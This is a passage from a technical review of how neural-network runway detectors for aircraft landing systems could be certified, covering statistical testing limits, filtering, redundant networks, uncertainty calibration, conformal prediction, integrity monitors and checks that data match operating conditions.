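| 90% | 75,000 | 7.5 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the assessor's prior belief reduces the testing needed. An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the system meets a goal stricter than the limit is already 95% confident that it meets the limit, and needs no test. One who starts at 90% needs only enough testing to raise that confidence to 95%. The method requires the assessor to state the belief openly, and no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal. But the case for meeting the limit then rests mostly on the belief rather than the test.

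A single failure also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one fatality raises this to 3.9 billion. Their model allows for the possibility that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever cause a fatality, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

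In the vehicle example, the 90% confidence could rest largely on simple backup safety channels that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Nobody has an equally good reason to be 90% sure that a runway detector fails on fewer than one approach in a billion.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose basing prior confidence in a network on its development. They treat the out-of-sample error as the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure for systems that act only when called upon. Generalization bounds and proofs that small disturbances don't change the output would support the prior confidence, which failure-free operation would then strengthen. Complexity bounds could therefore be useful even when they are too loose to use alone. At present, however, a bound of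 several percent can't justify any confidence in a goal of 10⁻⁹. A test-set bound is tighter, but a developer who uses a test to justify the prior can't also count that test as new evidence.

### When success is too good to be true

Conservative Bayesian inference usually assumes that tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this assumption and found that a long run without failures can then reduce confidence.

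In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. At first, successful tests raise the assessor's confidence. But the assessor also gives some probability to the test outcomes being linked, in the worst case so tightly that if the first test succeeds, all the others do too. A million successes are then as likely as one, whereas under the favourable hypothesis of independent tests and a small but nonzero failure rate, an unbroken run of successes becomes less likely as it grows. A longer run therefore gives more support to the hypothesis that the outcomes are linked.

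The runway detector could complete a run without recorded failures if all the film came from clear days, or if the labels shared the detector's mistakes. A test team that never sees a failure should therefore check whether its tests could expose one. Salako and Zhao found scenarios in which a few isolated failures give more confidence than none, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

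Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might be perfect. If an assessor assigns a probability of 70% to perfection and 10% to linked outcomes, confidence levels off at about 87.5%. Perfection may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but hardly for an image network, which will almost certainly make some errors.

### Simulating rare failures

If real approaches are scarce, the developer can simulate them. By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Simulation also lets the developer choose which situations to examine most often.

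The main technique for this is importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then gives each failure less weight. Suppose a low sun, haze and a wet runway occur together in one approach in 100,000, and the detector fails on 1% of these approaches and on no others. Its failure rate is then 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the developer would need about 100 million real approaches to see ten failures. In a simulation of 10,000 runs, the developer can include this combination in about 1,000, of which about ten will fail. The combination is then 10,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With ten failures, the estimated rate is 10 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷, which matches the true rate.

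The developer gets this result with a ten-thousandth of the approaches, but only by knowing which conditions to concentrate on. The other 9,000 runs contained no failures, which limits the error rate in ordinary conditions only to about one in 3,000. If the detector also failed on one ordinary approach in a million because of an unusual pattern of tyre marks, its true failure rate would be about eleven times the estimate, and the simulation would probably miss these failures. Some methods search for dangerous situations automatically by shifting the simulation towards conditions that have already caused problems, but they can find only situations the simulator can produce.

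The estimate also depends on how often the combination occurs and how realistic the images are. If haze in the simulator is easier to see through than real haze, the detector might fail on 1% of the simulated approaches and 10% of the real ones, and more simulated runs wouldn't correct the error. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require fully specified prior beliefs, detailed failure data or validated simulation models. Validating the simulator at these rates takes real approaches in the rare conditions, although far fewer than 30 million. A developer needs about 300 real approaches with the dangerous combination, all without a failure, to check that the detector fails on at most 1% of such approaches.

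### Evidence gathered in service

Airliners already make tens of millions of approaches a year, and a developer could use some of them to test the detector. It would be installed without being connected to the pilots' display, and its output would be compared with the aircraft's known position. If 100 aircraft each made 3,000 one-hour flights a year, they would record 300,000 approaches. If the approaches were independent and the detector made no mistakes, one year of data would be enough for a limit of 10⁻⁵, but the same fleet would need 100 years for a limit of 10⁻⁷.

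The developer could also connect the detector and expand its use in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation so far justifies a limited amount of further operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 300,000 failure-free approaches imply about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 3,000 and a 50% chance in the next 300,000, so a regulator could allow the smaller step first. This limits the early risk, but the people on those flights still bear it. Current rules for aircraft also require the applicant to show the failure rate before approval.

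A safe landing in the service records does not show that the runway outline was correct, because the pilot may have ignored it. Similarly, in Salako and Muhammad's vehicle example, a safe outcome after a monitor has made the car brake doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs which record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the detector, such a log would mix missing outlines with misplaced ones, which belong to different failure conditions.

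Changes to the network or its surroundings reduce the value of earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and then moves to another. An assessor who is certain that the second city is no more dangerous can reuse all the evidence. At 99% certainty, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The same calculation applies when the developer releases a new version, so even a small doubt about a retrained detector could require years of further flying. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the old evidence a reduced weight instead of accepting or discarding all of it. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so that new evidence updates the estimates for the situations it comes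 from.

The severity of the failure condition decides whether direct demonstration is practical. The table gives the failure-free hours required at 95% confidence, assuming one independent use of the detector per hour, and the time the fleet of a hundred aircraft would take to fly them. Any correlation between flights increases these figures.

| Required rate per flight hour | Large airplanes | Light airplanes, one piston engine | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 aircraft | Direct demonstration |
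|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | Minor | 3,000 | 4 days | Practical |
| 10⁻⁴ | – | Major | 30,000 | 5 weeks | Practical |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | Hazardous | 300,000 | 1 year | Practical for a large, costly programme |
| 10⁻⁶ | – | Catastrophic | 3 million | 10 years | Only with long service records |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | – | 30 million | 100 years | Impractical |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | – | 3 billion | 10,000 years | Impractical |

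## What filters, redundancy and error estimates can take over from the network

Testing cannot practically show that a network fails less than once in ten million flight hours, but a network rarely has to meet that rate alone. A landing system also has software that compares each image with earlier ones. It can check the detected corners against the known dimensions of the runway, and it may have a second network. If these other parts catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, a network that fails once in 10,000 approaches is reliable enough to meet the requirement for a hazardous failure condition on a large airplane. Engineers make the same argument for pumps and sensors, but the argument holds only if the other parts work in the situations where the network fails.

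### Combining successive images

Cima and colleagues treat the network as another noisy sensor and pass its output to a tracking filter. They restrict the network to single images and leave everything that depends on time to conventional software. For each new image, the Kalman filter, the best-known filter of this kind, uses its last estimate of the aircraft's position and speed to predict where the runway should appear. It then moves this prediction part of the way towards the network's reading, taking a smaller step when the reading is more uncertain. If the network finds no runway in an image, the filter continues with the prediction alone.

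Suppose the network misses the runway in 1% of images, and the filter can bridge four missing readings but not five. If the misses are independent, the chance that the network misses the runway in five given consecutive images is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But neighbouring images look alike, so one miss makes another more likely. If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, the chance rises to 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 × 10⁻³. At ten images a second, the filter would then lose the runway about four times in every ten one-minute approaches. To bring the chance back to 10⁻¹⁰, the filter would have to bridge about 175 missing readings, relying on prediction alone for more than 17 seconds.

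| How the misses occur (1% of images in every case) | Chance that five given images are all missed |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One miss in 100 belongs to an approach that fails throughout, the rest are independent | 10⁻⁴ |
| A miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ |
| All in approaches that fail throughout | 10⁻² |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer, because the network would look almost ideal in testing. Ninety-nine misses in a hundred are harmless, but the remaining one makes the result a million times worse than it would be if misses were independent. The share of lasting failures sets a minimum for the result that no filter of reasonable length can lower.

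Cima and colleagues expect some errors to be isolated, so that changing a single pixel might be enough to correct them. They expect others to come in runs, because the aircraft has entered a region of the ODD where the training data were sparse or the task is harder. They want developers to look for such regions by measuring the average error separately in different parts of the ODD.

Filters also average out small inaccuracies. If ten readings are each typically off by four pixels and their errors are independent, the combined estimate is typically off by 1.3 pixels. If the correlation between the errors is 0.9, the combined estimate is typically off by about 3.8 pixels, but a filter designed for independent errors still calculates 1.3. The standard theory requires errors that are zero on average, of known size, and uncorrelated with one another and with the random disturbances to the aircraft's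 motion. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, because the Kalman filter is the best linear method even when they don't.

A generalization bound establishes none of these conditions, because it limits only the average size of the error. A detector that places every runway five pixels too far to the left could satisfy a bound, and filtering would not remove this offset. Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data or, if that fails, identifying the cases in which the error occurs and handling them separately. The developer can then test statistically whether the average error is zero.

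Their report applies this analysis to a Daedalean system that uses a camera to warn of nearby aircraft. For confidentiality, the public edition omits the fault tree and the section on how the system's tracker and network work together. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much the company says its filter reduces the failure rate.

### Sharing out the assurance levels

A more radical approach is to guard the network with simpler parts instead of relying on its quality. In ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, a complex function controls the aircraft, a trusted monitor checks that function, and a switch transfers control to a trusted backup when the monitor detects a problem. Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it drifting too far,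 or if the network's output conflicts with that of a conventional vision algorithm.

They doubt that this works in general. A taxiing aircraft can simply stop as a backup, though stopping on an active runway is not always safe, and an aircraft on approach cannot stop at all. A monitor that can recognize a misplaced runway may have to be as complex as the detector, and the developer would then do better to put that complexity into the detector. The switch can also introduce failures. Even a perfect monitor only reveals failures, so a detector that fails on half of all approaches remains useless. They conclude that the network, filter and input monitor together need a high assurance level, which a backup of this kind cannot reduce. EASA has not recognized the ASTM standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

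Revealing a failure still helps a great deal. In the traffic-warning system, an unannounced loss of the function is classed as hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course, but only as minor if the system tells the crew that it has stopped working. On the scale for large airplanes, this raises the permitted rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The strict limit then applies only when the network fails and the monitor doesn't report it. If the network fails at a rate of 10⁻³, the monitor may miss at most one failure in 10,000, counting all the failures that are hard to notice.

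### Two networks instead of one

A second network can serve as the monitor. If two networks fail independently, each on one approach in 10,000, both fail on one approach in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. If a common cause, such as glare on the camera, produces 10% of each network's failures, both fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁵. That is a thousand times worse, and a third network with the same weakness would not help. To keep the joint rate near 10⁻⁸, common causes may account for no more than about one in 10,000 of each network's failures.

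Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the experimenters ran each program on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who work separately can still get the same difficult cases wrong, and networks trained on similar images may too.

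There is little direct evidence about runway detectors. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, compared two detectors trained on the same images. They plotted how well each detector's box overlapped the true runway and saw no clear correlation between the two detectors' scores. This is mildly encouraging, but both detectors found nearly every runway, so the plot mostly shows small misalignments on images that both handled well and provides almost no information about rare, complete failures.

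When an applicant duplicates a function to improve reliability, EASA wants particular care taken to ensure that the improvement is real, for example by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. At low failure rates, this check needs no less testing than evaluating the pair directly. In 300,000 independent approaches, a network that fails once in 10,000 will fail about 30 times. If the second network succeeds on all 30, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that it shares at most about 10% of the first one's failures. The joint failure rate is then at most 10⁻⁵, the same bound that follows directly from 300,000 approaches without a joint failure.

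The most complete public design of this kind is the airport sign reader in *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023). The team's earlier version had one network at assurance level D and only informed the pilots. The new version can sound a warning or apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance, so it needs level C. It has two level D networks and a monitor that compares their outputs. If both networks detect the same type of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

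Dmitriev and colleagues deliberately made the two networks different. One is a single-stage detector in MATLAB, trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a two-stage detector in Python, trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them, and the requirements also call for different hardware. Comparing the outputs is a further safeguard, because two wrong answers pass the comparison only if they are similar.

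However, the monitor's tolerance is generous. It measures agreement by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and it accepts any value of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can therefore be offset sideways by half their width and still count as agreeing. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The average agreement was only 0.66, so a strict threshold would have made the system unavailable too often.

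They argue for independence from the way they built the networks and do not measure how often both fail on the same sign. This argument matters because they justified five of the 23 additional certification objectives they analysed for level C by the architecture alone, including those on tracing requirements and on test coverage. Yet both networks process images from the aircraft's forward-facing camera, so a raindrop on it could hide a sign from both. The two simulators may also share simplifications, such as signs that are too clean. One data set that the team traced to its requirements has 552 images. Even with no joint failures on that many independent images, the joint failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

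It is also unclear whether EASA would accept the split into two level D networks. For now, Issue 02 of its guidance rules out lowering the assurance level of items within one machine-learning constituent. Separate constituents may have different levels, so the design might qualify if each network counted as its own constituent.

### Networks that report their own uncertainty

A filter needs an estimate of how reliable each reading is, and many networks can supply one. A classifier gives a score for each possible answer, and a runway detector can report an expected error for each corner. Such estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

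Modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated and a 2017 study that found the opposite for newer, larger ones. Developers can correct the scores after training with a simple rescaling fitted to separate data. But a network's learned uncertainty estimates are meaningful only for inputs like those in its training data. On an unfamiliar runway, both the reading and its estimated error may be wrong.

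A prediction can also be perfectly calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular inputs, as *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) illustrates. If 5% of images are hazy, a detector's 95% regions could contain the true corner in 99% of clear images and only 19% of hazy ones. The developer has to check calibration separately for haze, low sun and every other condition that might matter, and each check needs its own data.

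*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a study led by Airbus researchers, adds uncertainty estimates to a finished detector without changing its predictions. This is attractive in certification, where a changed prediction may mean repeating the evaluation. The method freezes the network, trains small additional parts to estimate the size and direction of the likely error at each corner, and calibrates these estimates on separate data.

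They tried two shapes for the error distribution. The bell curve suits most filters, but the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, better matched the actual errors on a standard collection of everyday photographs. The choice matters at the error rates relevant to avionics. An error of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million readings under a bell curve, but about once in 480 under a fairly heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, such as one with four degrees of freedom. A test of 95% regions would hardly distinguish the two.

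### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors directly, so it needs no assumptions about how errors are distributed. Zouzou and colleagues apply it to the first stage of a landing system, where a detector draws a box around the runway. A second network then locates the runway's corners inside the box. Later stages perform worse if the box cuts off part of the runway, so the researchers enlarge every box by a margin calculated from the detector's past errors.

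For one side of the box, the developer runs the frozen detector on n calibration images that played no part in training and records how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one. The developer then chooses a permitted miss rate α, sorts the n distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Every future box gets this distance as its margin on that side. The guarantee is

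P(the true edge lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is mostly counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. With 99 calibration images and an α of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest calibration error. The new error exceeds this margin only if it is among the five largest of the 100 errors, which has a probability of 5%.

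This also shows why small miss rates need many images. The position in the list cannot be higher than n, so (1 − α)(n + 1) must not exceed n, and n must therefore be at least 1/α − 1. With fewer images, the guarantee holds only for an infinitely large box. Zouzou and colleagues divide α equally among the four sides of the box, which raises the minimum to 4/α − 1.

For a miss rate α of 10⁻⁵, one side needs 99,999 images, a third of the 300,000 that a failure-free test requires at 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee needs fewer because it is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets, with no separate confidence parameter δ. At the minimum size, the margin is the largest error in the calibration set, and in about 37% of calibration sets that margin is too small to keep the true miss rate at or below α. An applicant who wants 95% confidence in the margin actually installed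 needs about 3/α images, which removes the saving, because testing whether new errors stay below the largest one seen is equivalent to the failure-free test.

| Permitted miss rate α | Minimum images, one side | Minimum images, four sides | Images for 95% confidence in the margin, one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 79 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 399 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3,999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 399,999 | 300,000 |

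Because the method averages over images, it can hide a weakness in haze, as calibration can. Near-identical video frames add as little information here as in any other test. Zouzou and colleagues also note that the guarantee requires calibration data that match the conditions of use.

In their experiment they set α at 30%, so at least 70% of the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway. The measured coverage ranged from 73.9% to 77.1% across two detectors and two ways of enlarging the boxes. They attribute the surplus to the cautious division of α among the sides. The boxes grew by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side. On a strict score that counts only boxes containing the entire runway, the detectors rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%, although both had scored above 96% on the usual measure. The method therefore repairs a fault that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. But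 a miss rate of up to 30% is far above 10⁻⁵, and extending the guarantee to that level would take a calibration set hundreds of times larger than their entire test collection of 2,315 images.

### Checking the corners against one another

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes monitors for vision-based landing that estimate uncertainty from those that check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. The second kind has a precedent in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite navigation receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all their signals agree on one position.

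*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to runway corners. Four corners provide eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for checking. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the detected corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these locations with the detected ones. It divides each discrepancy by the network's expected error, squares the results and adds them. If the sum is larger than chance would explain, the system rejects the image.

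Their best network was off by an average of half a pixel on synthetic images of many runways, and they say that further studies on real images are needed. They tested the check on a smaller network by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres, to imitate a mistake they had seen the network make. The sums for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases.

The network was slightly overconfident, and the suggested correction is to increase its error estimates by about 20%. Overconfidence of this size has a larger effect in the tails of the error distribution. With a threshold meant to reject one good image in 100,000, a network that understates its errors by this much would cause a false alarm on about one good image in 3,000.

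The more serious weakness is that corner errors can be correlated. This kind of check catches a corner that is inconsistent with the others, but if the network shifts all four in the same direction, the result looks like a valid runway seen from a slightly different position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault when they are perfectly correlated.

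Passing the check also does not establish how large an undetected error could be. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate a limit on this error, known in satellite navigation as a protection level. For each corner, they find the fault that would move the estimated position furthest while remaining hard to detect. They then take the largest of these displacements and add an allowance for ordinary noise. If the result exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew uses other instruments.

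The simulation used a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, seen from 1 km away, with a typical error of one pixel and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵. With only the four corners, the protection level along the flight path was over 400 metres. With 30 points along the runway's edges, it fell below 26 metres. At a distance of 2 km, knowing the aircraft's orientation from other sensors reduced the protection level along the flight path from more than 700 metres to less than 140, and the sideways protection level to about 2.5 metres. Engineers can calculate how much the extra points and sensors help without knowing anything about the network's internals.

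But the calculation also requires the probability that the network badly misplaces a corner. Satellite operators can estimate the equivalent fault probability from years of records. Bruvik and colleagues found no such records for neural networks, so they assumed a probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner and independence between corners. With four corners, the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. If faults are independent, the probability that two or more corners fail together is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible. If instead one corner fault in ten also affected a second corner, the probability of a double fault would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the total permitted risk.

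Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use requires a limit on the deployed detector's fault rate per corner, which a test-set bound can provide. About 30,000 independent approaches without a fault would support a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, compared with 30 million for 10⁻⁷. The rate of double faults needs a limit too. To show that it is at most 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the permitted risk, the developer would need three million approaches without a double fault.

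## Showing that the data match the conditions of operation

If a runway detector completes 300,000 independent approaches without a failure, the resulting limit of 10⁻⁵ on its failure probability per approach holds in service only if the same kinds of approaches occur there in the same proportions. Complexity bounds and test-set bounds both assume that the development data and the operational data are drawn independently from one distribution. If the development data come from a distribution P and the operational data from a distribution Q, the bound limits the error under P, but the safety assessment needs the error under Q.

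Cima and colleagues call a fit between the inputs and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee on unseen data. Counting approaches instead of images brings the data closer to independence but does not address a difference between P and Q.

### Ranges without frequencies

The ODD would be the natural place to write down the operating distribution, but experts can approve an ODD without knowing how often a condition such as haze occurs. Under objective DA-03, EASA has the applicant list the parameters of the network's ODD and trace them to the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The network's list can be longer because it includes properties of the input, such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera. The range of one parameter may depend on another. For example,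 a developer could allow a greater distance from the runway in clear air than in haze. Experts then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out the concept of an operational design domain (ODD) that underlies the planned EUROCAE and SAE standard. It describes an ODD by its parameters, the admissible range of each and, "when relevant", how often the values occur over a given period. These frequencies are always relevant to a generalization bound, because the out-of-sample error is an average weighted by them.

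Even the specified ranges can be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff function whose specification stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during takeoff, so if they use the function, the real range might extend to Mach 0.5. The developer would discover the missing requirement while the function was in service.

A parameter missing from the ODD is harder to notice than a wrong range. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie within every declared range but would have fallen outside the ODD if its designers had listed one more parameter. For example, a runway detector might encounter a runway that a construction crew has partly covered with sheeting. The distance, visibility and sun angle are all in range, so checking the ranges would not reveal the problem.

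In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write the ODD as a table, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars, with one column for the distribution of each parameter and another for the sensor that measures it. They assume that any condition missing from the table does not affect the system, and the developer has to validate each such assumption.

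This is a clear improvement, but one distribution per parameter does not determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose the table specifies low sun in 10% of images and haze in 10%. The two could occur together in 0% to 10% of images. If the detector fails on half the images with both and on no others, its error rate could be 0% to 5%.

Developers can also derive the ODD from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that places a smooth bump, called a kernel, around each recorded combination of parameter values. Together, the bumps give every possible combination a score between 0 and 1, and those scoring above a threshold belong to the ODD. The method sets the threshold using held-out data and a chosen limit on how often it may wrongly exclude a valid condition. If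 a combination known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the bumps near it.

The resulting ODD can capture dependencies between parameters that no expert would have written down. But the method merges repeated records before it places the bumps, and keeps the number of visits only as evidence of coverage. A condition that occurred once therefore affects the shape of the ODD as much as one that occurred 10,000 times, so even an ODD derived entirely from service data defines a region without the frequency of each condition in it.

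### Counting what the data cover

The applicant verifies under DM-07 that the data meet their requirements, including completeness and representativeness, and confirms under DM-08 that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness but does not specify how to demonstrate that level.

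EASA's example of a completeness check divides each parameter's range into bins, treats each combination of bins as a cell, and counts the data points in each cell. With eight parameters and ten bins for each, there are 10⁸ cells. Even if no two of 300,000 test images shared a cell, 99.7% of the cells would be empty. If images fell into the cells evenly and at random, the developer would need about 1.9 billion images to fill them all. Real traffic is far from even, so filling the rarest cells would take many more.

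Under another objective, LM-16, EASA asks only that the applicant evaluate the network's performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations of bins, and a few hundred well-chosen images could cover all 2,800 combinations. Such a test could still miss a failure that occurs only when a low sun, haze and a wet runway coincide.

Stefani and colleagues tried counting cells on a collision-avoidance system with five input variables. Dividing the relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, the time to closest approach into 60 and the previous advice into nine gave 55,296,000 cells. They reduced this number in several steps:

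| Step | Cells remaining |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advice and keep the other aircraft level | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that cannot become dangerous | 76,416 |
| Cells that the existing data cover | 2,001 |

The third row of the table has a physical justification. The system's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, so it can close a vertical gap of at most 533 feet in the ten seconds before the closest approach. The vertical threshold for a near collision adds 100 feet, so Stefani and colleagues could exclude level aircraft more than 633 feet above or below. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically.

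Their existing data consisted of 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.6% of the remaining cells. This is unsurprising, because the scenarios behind the data were not designed for coverage, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. Before harmless encounters were removed, the rows occupied 6,455 cells, an average of about 300 rows per cell. The method's most useful result is probably its list of empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

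Most of the reduction comes from the second row, which is less well justified than the third. The previous advice is still an input to the system, and other aircraft do climb and descend. If a network gave bad advice only for certain values of these variables, full coverage of the 76,416 cells would not reveal it. Stefani and colleagues use a small example to explain the method and leave its use on a large ODD to future work.

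A cell counts as covered when it contains one data point, whether or not the network handled that point correctly. Coverage also does not depend on how likely each cell is, so a data set with one image in every cell would be complete but would represent service only if all the cells were equally common.

### Comparing frequencies

A data set is representative, in EASA's definition, if its points are drawn independently from the input space according to the right distribution. Efforts to make a data set complete can make it less representative. One completeness check from the MLEAP project uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plots the data along two or three of them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters and adding examples where there are gaps. But most airliners descend to the runway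 at about three degrees, so a representative collection of airline approaches would have a dense cluster, and thinning it would move the data away from the right distribution.

The developer can avoid this conflict by training the network on an evenly spread collection and keeping the test set representative. This works with a test-set bound, which holds however the engineers trained the network, but not with a complexity bound, which requires the training data to follow the operating distribution. EASA wants particular attention to both even spread and representativeness in each of the training, validation and test sets.

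For single parameters, such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests standard goodness-of-fit tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of the data below each value with the share expected in service and takes the largest difference. At the usual 5% level, the data fail if this difference exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the sample size. With 100 approaches, the threshold is 14 percentage points, so data with a low sun in 2% of approaches could often pass even if the share in service is 12%. With 10,000 approaches, the threshold is 1.4 points. A small data set therefore passes more easily than a large one, and a pass shows only that the difference was below the threshold. EASA also wants applicants to set the requirements for a check before choosing it, so that they don't pick a test because the data will pass it.

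Testing one parameter at a time is a projection, meaning that it reduces each image to one number and ignores the rest. A projection can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one. If the brightness values do not match, the images do not match either. If the brightness values do match, the images may still differ in every other respect. In the following case, the data and the service agree exactly on both parameters:

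| Condition | Share of the data | Share of service |
|---|---|---|
| Neither low sun nor haze | 80% | 90% |
| Low sun only | 10% | 0% |
| Haze only | 10% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 10% |

Low sun and haze each occur in 10% of the images in both columns. If the detector fails on half the images with both conditions and on no others, a test finds no errors, while the error rate in service is 5%. Checking all pairs of parameters would reveal this mismatch, but data can match on every pair and still differ on a combination of three. The list of parameters for images also can never be complete because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds.

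Some MLEAP methods examine the images themselves. Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable the values in a sample are, so an image of clear sky has low entropy and an image of a city has high entropy. EASA suggests that entropy could reveal parts of a data set that are too complex for the number of examples they contain. Sample-wise similarity compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets, to see whether one preserves the characteristics of the other. Neither method can detect conditions that are missing from both data sets.

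The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes trials of methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data, first on small public data sets and then on aviation tasks, including collision avoidance and the inspection of aircraft for damage. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, and none of the methods could isolate even some of them. Every method needed careful expert analysis, and experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. The researchers still found the methods useful for organizing an assessment. At a presentation of the project, EASA (2024) described a "notable lack of tools" designed for the two properties.

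EASA and Daedalean's first report describes the most general check, a distribution discriminator, which takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. It must return a high probability for data sets from that distribution and a low one for others. Developers can build it any way they like and test it without labels, which makes it easy to verify. But they can test whether it gives mismatched data a low probability only on mismatches they have thought of, so a discriminator that recognizes night and snow may overlook sheeting on the runway.

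A discriminator is also poor at detecting very small differences. Suppose it receives single images, half from the data and half from service, and classifies each by source. If the two distributions differ by only 10⁻⁵, in the measure defined below, even the best possible discriminator is right 50.0005% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from chance by counting correct classifications would take tens of billions of images.

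### What a mismatch can cost

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of situations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same situation. The images on which the detector fails are one such set. Its probability in service can therefore exceed its probability in the data by at most the distance:

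E_Q ≤ E_P + TV(P, Q)

Here E_P and E_Q are the detector's error rates under the two distributions. The inequality holds for any network, provided the correct answer for a given image is the same under both.

A different limit applies if no situation is more than M times as common in service as in the data. Each kind of failure then occurs at most M times as often, so

E_Q ≤ M × E_P

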